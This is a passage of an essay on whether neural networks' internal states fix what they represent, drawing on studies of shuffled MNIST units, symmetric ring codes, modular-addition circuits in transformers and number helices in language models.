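Lässig also trained a decoder, a separate network that receives a shuffled similarity matrix and predicts the digit of one unit. Lässig trained it on 800 labelled networks and tested it on 200 others. Here are the percentages of units each method identified correctly. Guessing would get 10%.

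| How the networks learned | Trying every assignment | Decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 10% | 10% |
| Standard training | 38.3% | About 25% |
| Training with dropout | 100% | About 75% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, here 20% of the hidden units on average, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Lässig's explanation is that each output unit then has to draw on many hidden units, and digits that share features end up with similar weights. The networks classified digits about equally well with and without dropout.

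The 38.3% is an average of scores with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so the method must have identified nearly all the units in some networks and few in others. With standard training, the correct assignment fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones, so small differences between networks could make a wrong one fit best. An exact symmetry among the digits can't explain the failures, because it would have prevented a perfect score with dropout too.

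We should expect some variation in the similarities, because they can change without changing what a network does. Suppose two output units have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) from two hidden units, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we halve the first hidden unit's activity and double its outgoing weights, the outputs stay the same, but the weights become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.6.

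In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study how much hidden activity can vary among two-layer linear networks that compute the same function. These networks only multiply their input by two weight matrices. Almost any hidden activity is possible, and the paper constructs a solution in which the activity patterns for a set of items form the shape of an elephant. But the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same similarity matrix for hidden activity and the same similarities among their output weights. Their hidden activity differs only by rotations and reflections.

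Braun and colleagues also show that a network has little of this freedom if it has to withstand random changes to its weights. Dropping a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so a similar requirement may be why dropout made Lässig's networks so alike. Lässig's networks aren't linear, though, and nobody has tested this explanation on them.

### Why two units are not enough

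Lässig repeated the decoder experiment with fewer output units. With five, the decoder was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With two, it did no better than guessing.

Two units have only one cosine similarity between them, and it is the same whichever unit comes first. Swapping them is therefore an exact symmetry, and a decoder with unlimited training would still be right only 50% of the time. This result depends on using cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the weights. If the unit for 0 always had larger weights than the unit for 1, a comparison that kept the sizes could tell them apart.

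With more units, the decoder's accuracy depends on the whole similarity matrix. It dropped substantially when Lässig gave the decoder only one unit's similarities to the others.

### What the labelled networks contribute

If we had one shuffled network and nothing to compare it with, its similarity matrix might show that all ten units have different positions, but nothing in the matrix would connect any position with the numeral 7. That connection comes from the reference networks, whose units had known digits. The experiment shows that if we know which digit each unit represents in five networks, we can find the corresponding units in another.

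Lässig considers the objection that the matching is itself an external decoder, like the program that opens an image file, and replies that the matching discovers a structure already in the networks, whereas a file format is an arbitrary convention. As evidence, Lässig notes that the method also worked well when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers.

The reply seems right about the structure but not about the labels. If a stranger had marked the reference units with ten Greek letters, the matching would have worked just as well, but we would have learned only which unit corresponds to the one marked δ. Someone who thinks a unit represents 7 simply by occupying this position can accept that. But position alone may not be enough, because a rigid structure can still match the wrong domain, as the four siblings matched the railway.

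Lässig accepts part of this. The study measures how ambiguous a unit is given that it belongs to a digit classifier, which leaves only ten candidates, and Lässig would like to do without that context. A decoder could also tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for networks with dropout and 84.3% for the others. But the decoder only had to choose between two options, and it had seen labelled examples of both.

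Schnaus and colleagues use less labelling. They take the similarities among categories of pictures from a vision model and the similarities among descriptions of the same categories from a language model, then look for the pairing of categories and descriptions that makes the two sets of similarities agree. The program isn't given the correct pairings, but it can use facts such as cats being more like dogs than aeroplanes. This worked to some degree for many sets of categories, though how well it worked depended heavily on the set. The pictures were still sorted into categories beforehand, and the descriptions supplied the names.

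### Pixels and their mirror images

In a second experiment, Lässig shuffled the 784 input units and tried to recover where in the picture each one belonged. The number of possible orderings has more than 1,900 digits, so only the decoder could attempt this. Its task was to predict how far a pixel is from the centre. For the pixel in row *r* and column *c*, both numbered from 0 to 27, the distance is

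√((*r* − 13.5)² + (*c* − 13.5)²)

Lässig scored the predictions by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of their squared error to that of always guessing the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The decoder scored 0.844 for networks with standard training, 0.695 for networks with dropout and about 0 for untrained ones. Always guessing the average distance would typically be wrong by about 4 pixels, while a decoder that scores 0.844 would typically be wrong by about 1.6.

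Part of this may be easy. The edges of MNIST images are almost always blank, so the weights from those pixels receive little training signal. A decoder could learn to recognise such weights and predict a large distance.

The more important limitation is that mirrored pixels are equally far from the centre. For example, the pixels in row 10 at columns 4 and 23 are both at a distance of √102.5, or about 10.1. Turning the picture upside down or by a quarter-turn also preserves these distances. A decoder could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing left from right or top from bottom.

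Left and right might be recoverable from these networks, since handwritten digits are not symmetrical and a mirrored 2 is an unusual shape. Training a decoder to predict each pixel's column would test this. But if the networks had trained on randomly flipped digits, each network would be just as likely as the same network with all its input weights mirrored. After shuffling, the two would have the same similarity matrix, so no decoder could predict which side a pixel was on better than chance.

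### Four neurons on a ring

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study what happens when the data have a symmetry of this kind. Their simplest model represents directions around a circle with four neurons, whose preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, where the offset φ can be any angle. A neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction if that angle is less than 90°, and zero otherwise.

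Three evenly spaced neurons wouldn't be enough, because some directions would activate only one of them. That neuron would respond the same way to directions 10° clockwise and 10° anticlockwise of its preferred one.

We can recover the stimulus from four neurons by drawing an arrow for each one, pointing in its preferred direction with a length equal to its activity, and adding the arrows. If the stimulus is at 0° and the offset is 0°, only the neuron at 0° is active, and its arrow has length 1 and points to 0°. If the offset is 45°, the neurons at 45° and 315° both have an activity of about 0.71, and their arrows add up to the same arrow as before. This works for every stimulus and every offset if the arrows turn with the neurons, so all these networks do the same thing.

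Their similarity matrices are different, though. Here the similarity of two stimuli is the sum of the products of the four neurons' activities:

| Two directions | Similarity with offset 0° | Similarity with offset 45° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° and 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0° and 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 45° and 135° | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0° and 180° | 0 | 0 |

With an offset of 0°, the directions 0° and 90° each activate a different neuron. With an offset of 45°, both activate the neuron at 45°. For any offset φ between 0° and 90°, their similarity is sin φ × cos φ.

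This happens because the neurons' activity can't go below zero. If it could, the similarity of two directions separated by an angle α would be 2 cos α, whatever the offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning the code leaves the full similarity matrix unchanged exactly when a single rotation or reflection of the activity patterns has the same effect as the turn. No rotation or reflection can do that here, because both preserve angles, and the patterns for 0° and 90° are at right angles with one offset and 60° apart with the other.

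Researchers often compare networks using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two similarity matrices agree. On four stimuli 90° apart, the networks with offsets of 0° and 45° score only about 0.82, even though they have the same function.

Matching the two networks without labels gives a different result, because all the similarities agree perfectly if we pair each direction in the first network with the direction 45° further round in the second. Pairing every direction with itself fits worse. A method that looks for the best fit would therefore report an excellent match but get the directions wrong.

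### Why training cannot choose an offset

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that no offset performs better than another if three conditions hold:

- All directions are equally common in the data.
- Turning the stimulus turns the correct answer by the same angle.
- The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, stays the same if the network's answer and the correct one turn together.

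Take any network that meets these conditions, and turn its preferred directions and its answers by 30°. It now responds to a stimulus at 70° as the old network responded to one at 40°, except that its answer is 30° further round. The correct answer is also 30° further round, so the loss is the same. Every stimulus for the new network corresponds in this way to one for the old network, and all stimuli are equally common, so the average loss is the same:

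loss(turned code, turned readout) = loss(code, readout)

The readout is the step that turns activity into an answer. The same argument applies to any angle and to other symmetries, including reflections. Random noise in the neurons doesn't affect the result unless the noise depends on the absolute direction.

Each trained network still has some offset, which depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. In simulations, separate runs ended with different offsets. When training continued, the offset kept drifting, and the similarity matrix changed with it. Neuroscientists have recorded similarity matrices changing over time in the brain, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that one can't interpret such changes reliably without accounting for symmetries.

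Adding neurons makes the offset matter less to the similarity matrix. If each neuron still covers half the circle and the number of neurons *n* is a multiple of four, changing the offset varies the similarity of two directions 90° apart by a fraction (2/*n*) × tan(180°/*n*) of its maximum possible value. This fraction is 0.5 for 4 neurons, about 0.10 for 8 and about 0.025 for 16. But training can undo this effect. In one simulation, the weights of 15 neurons collapsed onto four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

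The effect also appeared with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce a single handwritten Japanese character at 180 different angles. Among the networks that ended up with 15 active neurons, the size of the offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity of two images 25° apart, but only 0.03 with the reproduction error.

### What can select an offset

The proof does not apply if some directions are special. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give the example of recognising rotated images when the upright, sideways and upside-down positions have a significance that others lack. They say the task then fixes the offset.

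The four-neuron model shows how this could happen. Suppose the network has to report whether a direction is within 90° of north. A neuron whose preferred direction is north is active for exactly those directions, so a readout from that neuron alone is always correct. If the nearest neuron's preferred direction is 30° from north, that neuron is active for a 30° range of directions more than 90° from north and inactive for a 30° range within 90° of it, so the readout is wrong for one direction in six. Training would then favour an offset that aligns one neuron's preferred direction with north.

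But a more flexible readout could use all four neurons to recover the exact direction and work out the answer from that. It would make no mistakes with any offset, so training would not favor one over another. An asymmetric task therefore makes performance depend on the offset only when combined with something else, such as a simple readout.

A penalty on activity could also favor some offsets over others. The four neurons' total activity is 1 for a stimulus at one neuron's preferred direction and about 1.41 for a stimulus halfway between two. If all directions are equally common, the average penalty is the same for every offset. But if the only stimuli are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the penalty is lowest when each neuron's preferred direction matches a different stimulus. This determines the similarity matrix but not which neuron goes with which direction, because a quarter-turn still maps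 the four stimuli onto themselves.

### Trying the digit test on the ring

Lässig's matching would fail on the four-neuron ring. The cosine similarity between the weights of neighbouring neurons is 0, and between those of opposite neurons −1, whatever the ring's offset. Suppose the reference network has neurons at north, east, south and west, and the test network's offset is 45°. The two similarity matrices agree perfectly under eight pairings of the neurons, one for each symmetry of a square, and every pairing gives the wrong direction for every neuron.

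If the gaps between preferred directions were all different, each neuron would have its own place in the matrix, and matching could identify it. But its preferred direction still could not be determined from the matrix, because rotating all the directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged. Lässig's digits don't have this problem, since no rearrangement of the ten digits turns pictures of one into pictures of another while leaving the whole collection unchanged.

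Anyone who can show the ring network a few stimuli can find its offset, so its neurons have particular preferred directions. Someone who has only the similarities among the weights cannot find that offset. But Lässig's argument starts from the idea that an experience depends on brain states alone, and suggests that relations among neurons determine its content. If the only relevant relations are those among the ring's neurons, they fix the angles between directions but not which direction is north. Someone who accepts both ideas would then have to conclude that the ring, considered alone, represents no particular direction.

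## The circles that networks learn for modular addition

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth chose the preferred directions of their four neurons by hand, but networks trained on modular addition learn on their own to arrange numbers around circles. Because the task is symmetric, each number can be interpreted in many ways.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock face with 113 hours. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and a sum of 113 or more wraps around to 0, so 50 + 100 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on this task. Their main network has one layer with 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is encoded as a list of 113 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3.

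There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorization alone couldn't explain the accuracy on sums the network hadn't trained on, so Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was doing.

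### Adding angles

The network places each number on several circles. Each circle has a frequency *k*, and the number *x* is at an angle of 360° × *kx*/113. If *k* is 14, adding 1 to a number moves it about 44.6° around the circle, so 3 is at 133.8° and 5 is at 223.0°. The two angles add up to 356.8°, which is the angle for 8.

The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, so it has to combine them with the usual formulas:

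cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then scores every possible answer. An answer at angle γ gets cos(α + β − γ), which is 1 if γ is the correct angle and less otherwise.

One circle isn't enough. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 0 is only 3.2° from 8, so it scores 0.998 as an answer to 3 + 5. On the circle with frequency 35, however, 0 and 8 are almost opposite each other. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the scores. If the five count equally, some answers to 3 + 5 score as follows:

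| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the answer 24, which is 16 away from the right one. The answer 9 is off by only 1 but scores very low, because consecutive numbers are at least 44.6° apart on every circle.

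### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. When they broke down the network's representation of the 113 numbers into waves, they found only six frequencies in more than negligible amounts, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each responded mainly to a single frequency.

They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, apparently because the formula left out some remnants of memorisation that the network had kept. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

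Four more networks, which started from different random weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the training method for addition modulo 31. Every method that led to grokking produced this algorithm, but the number of neurons that did most of the computation was about 154 out of 256 with a standard method and about 254 when they gave all the neurons equally strong learning signals.

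### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers call this procedure the clock. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that seemed to use a different one, the pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 3 and 5 at frequency 14, the halfway point is at 178.4°, and doubling this gives 356.8°, the angle for 8. (If the angles are more than half a turn apart, the halfway point is on the opposite side, but doubling removes the difference.)

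The pizza algorithm works poorly on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a neuron in a similar network, in which the useful signal is proportional to the square of the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers. The signal at that neuron's frequency is zero for exactly opposite numbers, so the network has to rely on other frequencies to add them.

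The clock and the pizza now look more alike than they once did. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of networks for addition modulo 59, including the two designs thought to produce clocks and pizzas. In both designs, the first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc, like the pizza's halfway points, and later layers turned the disc into a ring. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

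Another of their designs, which receives the two numbers side by side, arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all the designs as using one family of shapes. All of them start by placing the numbers on circles, so the question of which number is which applies to them all.

### Multiplying every number by 99

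If we multiply every number by 99 modulo 113, then 50 becomes 91, 100 becomes 69 and 37 becomes 47. The sum 50 + 100 = 37 becomes 91 + 69 = 47, which is also true. Every other true sum stays true, because 99*a* + 99*b* = 99(*a* + *b*).

Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 gives an automorphism of addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime, so no two numbers end up in the same place. There are no other automorphisms, because one that sends 1 to *u* must send 2, which is 1 + 1, to 2*u*, and so on for every other number. So there are 112 automorphisms, including multiplication by 1, which moves nothing.

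Multiplication leaves zero where it is. The other numbers form one orbit, since for any two of them, some multiplier takes the first to the second. For example, multiplying by 40 takes 3 to 120, which is 7 modulo 113. No other multiplier takes 3 to 7, so labeling one nonzero number determines the labels of all the rest.

Multiplying by 112 modulo 113 is the same as multiplying by −1. It exchanges 3 with 110, 5 with 108 and so on, which reflects every circle about the line through 0 and gives the mirror image of modular addition.

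We can relabel Nanda's network in the same way by renaming each number *x* as 99*x*, modulo 113, in both the inputs and the outputs, and leaving the connections unchanged. Since 8 × 99 is one more than a multiple of 113, the number now called *y* used to be called 8*y*. A circle that had frequency *k* under the old names therefore has frequency 8*k* under the new ones.

| Old frequency | Eight times this | After removing multiples of 113 | New frequency |
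| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 112 | 112 | 1 |
| 35 | 280 | 54 | 54 |
| 41 | 328 | 102 | 11 |
| 42 | 336 | 110 | 3 |
| 52 | 416 | 77 | 36 |

In the last column, 112 becomes 1 because frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* give the same circle, traced in opposite directions. The numbers on the first circle are now in numerical order, and the relabelled network still gets every sum right.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this relabelling to compare neurons in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They rename the numbers separately for each neuron so that the neuron's frequency becomes 1. Neurons from different networks then look alike, which they give as part of their evidence that the networks share one abstract algorithm.

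The number of automorphisms depends on the list of relations, as it did for the railway:

| Relations to preserve among the 113 numbers | Automorphisms |
| --- | --- |
| Addition | 112 |
| Addition, and which numbers are neighbours | 2 |
| Addition, and which number comes next | 1 |
| Addition and multiplication | 1 |

The first row relies on the 3 in a question and the 3 in an answer being the same thing. Nanda's network has separate weights for reading inputs and scoring answers, and it never receives its own answers as input. We could therefore add 5 to the name of every input and 10 to the name of every output. The sum 3 + 4 = 7 would become 8 + 9 = 17, and every other sum would also stay true. With 113 possible shifts for each of the 112 multipliers, there are 12,656 relabellings of this wider kind, and most of them rename zero. The experimenters rule out the shifts by using the same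 names for inputs and outputs.

### What stays the same

A statement about numbers may stay true under one relabelling and become false under another. For example, 3 is less than 9. Multiplying both by 99 modulo 113 gives 71 and 100, which keeps the order, but multiplying by −1 gives 110 and 104, which reverses it.

| Statement | 3 and 9 | 71 and 100 | 110 and 104 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second is three times the first | True | True | True |
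| The second is larger | True | True | False |
| They are six apart | True | False | True |
| The first is odd | True | True | False |

Only the first statement stays true under every relabelling. If *b* = 3*a*, then *ub* = 3*ua* for any multiplier *u*. The statements "*c* is halfway between *a* and *b*", meaning 2*c* = *a* + *b*, and "these four numbers add up to zero" also stay true. These relations fix the ratios between numbers but not the numbers themselves, much as a drawing with no scale shows that one wall is three times as long as another but not how long either is in metres.

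Relabelling the numbers also preserves the pattern of the network's most likely mistakes. He et al. show that in an idealised network that uses all the frequencies equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers to *a* + *b* are 2*a* and 2*b*. If the network tends to say that 3 + 5 is 6 or 10, its relabelled version tends to give the new labels of 6 and 10. Studying only the errors would therefore reveal no more about which number is which than studying the correct answers.

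### Where the frequencies come from

Nanda's other networks have different frequencies, and one might suspect that all the networks are the same apart from the names of the numbers. They aren't. Three of them have four frequencies each:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

In the last network, the frequency 51 is three times the frequency 17. Relabelling would preserve this ratio, but neither of the other networks has a frequency that is three times another, even modulo 113 and ignoring the direction of the circles. So the last network isn't a relabelling of either of the others, and those two aren't relabellings of each other.

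He and colleagues explain how a neuron gets its frequency. At the start of training, its random weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already well aligned. Growth speeds up as the frequency gets stronger, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron, a process they compare to a lottery.

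Any set of random starting weights is as likely as the set we would get by renaming the numbers. If the training sums are also chosen at random, a trained network and its relabelled version are equally likely, by the same reasoning as for the ring's offset.

Suppose someone shuffles the names of all 113 numbers in Nanda's main network, but tells us that the original frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. We can find zero from the network's answers, because it is the only number that leaves others unchanged when added to them. We can then call any other number 1, work out what the rest must be, and calculate the frequencies under these names. Of the 112 ways of doing this, only two give the right list. One restores the original names, and the other swaps every number with its negative. From the list, we could learn that a number was either 3 or 110, but not which.

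The list of frequencies helps narrow down the names only if the network uses just a few frequencies. He and colleagues trained a network on every sum modulo 23, and its 512 neurons used all 11 possible frequencies. Any relabelling of this network gives the same list, so the list would not narrow down the names at all.

### Three or minus three

When the network receives the number 3, its internal state includes a point at 133.8° on the first circle. What makes this state stand for 3 and not −3?

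Unlike *i*, the state has an identifiable cause. It occurs whenever the 1 is in a certain position in the input list, and a different state occurs when the 1 is in the position for 110. So the state is connected to one particular input token (one of the 113 symbols that the network can receive). But this connection doesn't explain why the token itself stands for 3. It does so because the experimenters wrote a program that uses it for 3.

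Two teams could use the same trained network with different code sheets for its tokens. The first team gives each token the meaning Nanda and colleagues gave it, and the second team gives it the negative of that number. If the first team enters 3 + 5, it gets 8. The second team reads the same tokens as −3 + −5 and the same output as −8, which is also correct, so both teams can use the network without finding a mistake.

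Looking at what training made the state do might help. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on accounts of representation that, much like Shea's, require a system to use an internal state in a way that explains the system's success. Some philosophers add that the state must have the function of representing its target, so that it can be mistaken. The paper cites the argument that training can supply such functions because it selects internal states for their effects.

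Nanda's circles do well on these criteria. Removing them ruins the network's performance, and training strengthened them because they led to right answers. But the criteria don't determine whether a state stands for 3 or −3. If the network answers 3 + 5 with the token for 9, the first team counts this as a mistake, and so does the second team, which reads the same tokens as −3 + −5 = −9. Any answer that is right on one team's sheet is right on the other's, so training rewarded the state equally for standing for 3 and for standing for −3.

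The choice of training sums is a more promising way to separate the two. Nanda and colleagues chose 30% of the sums at random, so the training data were not symmetric. For about 42% of sums, the training set contained either the sum or its mirror image but not both. For example, 3 might have appeared as the first number in 36 training sums and its mirror image, 110, in only 31. If we add "was in the training set" to the list of relations, all the nontrivial automorphisms almost certainly disappear.

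This makes every token identifiable, but in a way unrelated to its value. The bench at Barton distinguished the two inner stations in a similar way, but someone who knew only that one of them had a bench could not have said which was Barton. Another random choice could have given 110 the 36 sums and 3 the 31. We would still need the experimenters' sheet to know that the token that appeared 36 times is 3.

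We can also treat a point on one of the circles as a complex number, with the cosine as its real part and the sine as the coefficient of *i*. Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. Replacing *i* with −*i*, the other square root of −1, turns each angle into its negative, so the point for 3 becomes the point for −3.

Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, analysed Nanda's network in this way. They had to choose a sign for the sine axis, and they chose the one that made the network's computation look like ordinary multiplication instead of multiplication with *i* and −*i* swapped. They then changed the inputs by tiny amounts to see how closely the network followed ordinary multiplication. The network often stretched the circles, and it locally reversed orientation, as a mirror does, at between 1% and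 21% of the tested points, depending on the frequency. These reversals don't help to choose between the two readings, because the mirrored network has the same reversals at the mirrored points.

So the state of the network stands for 3 because of a label, just as the left-hand dot on a labelled card stands for Ashby. Without the experimenters and their sheets, the state would still differ from the other 112, but no fact would make it stand for 3 rather than 7 or 110. One could say that it partially refers to all the nonzero numbers, as Field might say of "*i*" and the two square roots of −1, provided that we choose values for the other states at the same time.

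### Numbers or positions in a cycle

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and then composing the rotations. "Rotations" fits the network well, but "numbers" implies more than the network uses. As a whole number, 3 comes after 2 and is less than 5, but nothing the network does depends on either fact. The network also can't distinguish 3 from 116, since both leave the same remainder when divided by 113.

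Suppose 113 people sit at a round table, and each input is an instruction to move some number of seats clockwise. Moving 50 seats and then 100 has the same result as moving 37. The network could combine these instructions without any change to its weights. It could also do so if the moves were anticlockwise, or if "one seat" meant a jump of eight. It has learned how 113 things combine when they form a single cycle, a structure mathematicians call a cyclic group.

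The same 113 tokens can form a different cycle if the task changes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 and reports that the network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. As Yildirim (2026) notes in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, the nonzero numbers form a cyclic group of order 112 under multiplication, so the exponents wrap round after 112 steps instead of the 113 for addition.

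Earlier studies had found that networks trained on multiplication use nearly all frequencies, which seemed to suggest a less orderly method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the researchers found this because they looked for waves along the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2, 3. Only a few frequencies stand out when the numbers are arranged by their exponents. The tokens themselves don't require either arrangement. The token for 9 is two steps from the token for 1 when arranged by exponent, and eight steps away in the ordinary sequence used for addition.

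Multiplication alone doesn't distinguish 3 from −3 either. Raising every number to the 57th power preserves all products, and it turns 3 into 110, which is −3 modulo 113. There are 48 such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. But a network that learned both addition and multiplication with the same tokens would have a rigid task, because 1 is the only nonzero number that equals its own square, and 3 is 1 + 1 + 1. A code sheet that called this token −3 would then give wrong answers to some multiplications. The network still wouldn't distinguish 3 from 116, because they are the same number in arithmetic with remainders.

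### Number helices in language models

Language models learn about numbers from text, where a number's size matters. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix winds round like a circle while also moving along its length, so it can represent a number's size as well as its position in a cycle. If one turn takes ten numbers, 3 and 13 have the same angle, but 13 is further along.

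Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm, combining the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of their sum. Altering the helix inside the models strongly affected addition and subtraction, and also affected multiplication, whole-number division and modular arithmetic.

A helix looks the same when you turn it end over end, but its ends change places. For the numbers from 0 to 99, this exchanges 0 with 99 and 3 with 96. It doesn't preserve addition, since 3 + 4 = 7 would become 96 + 95 = 92. Multiplying by a constant doesn't work either. Doubling would send 99 to 198, which is outside the range, and multiplying by −1 would make every number except 0 negative. So the only relabelling of these hundred numbers that preserves their sums is the one that leaves every number unchanged.

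The size of a number therefore removes the ambiguity that the circles leave, at least if the model uses the length of the helix as well as the angles. The structure could still match something other than numbers, such as lengths in whole centimetres. This second ambiguity is somewhat smaller for language models, because the token "3" appears in sentences about sheep, prices and dates as well as in sums.

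### Weekday circles

According to Fuentes and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) identified circular features that language models use for modular arithmetic, and tested their role by intervening on them. Some of these circles represent the days of the week, which have no order of size. A model can use them to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

This task differs from Nanda's because it combines a number with a day. Two days can't be added together, and no day acts as zero. If the number words keep their meanings, there are seven ways to relabel the days that leave true statements true, one for each rotation of the week. For example, moving every day forward by one turns "Wednesday is two days after Monday" into "Thursday is two days after Tuesday", which is also true. Reversing the week doesn't work, because "two days after" would become "two days before".

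So the calculations leave seven readings of the circle, and one named day is enough to choose between them. The network for modular addition also has named inputs, but its tokens occur only in sums, whereas the word "Saturday" occurs in much text that has nothing to do with counting days. If we moved only the day names in the training text on by one, people would have Sunday and Monday off work and dread going back on Tuesday. This would conflict with what the rest of the text implies about the working week, so a model trained on ordinary text has evidence against six of the seven readings.

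Suppose a researcher moves the point for Monday a seventh of the way round the circle, and the model then answers as if the question had been about Tuesday. This would show that the model uses the circle to calculate, but not which day each point represents, since any rotation of the day names would predict the same shift. The connection between the word "Monday" and that particular point identifies the day.
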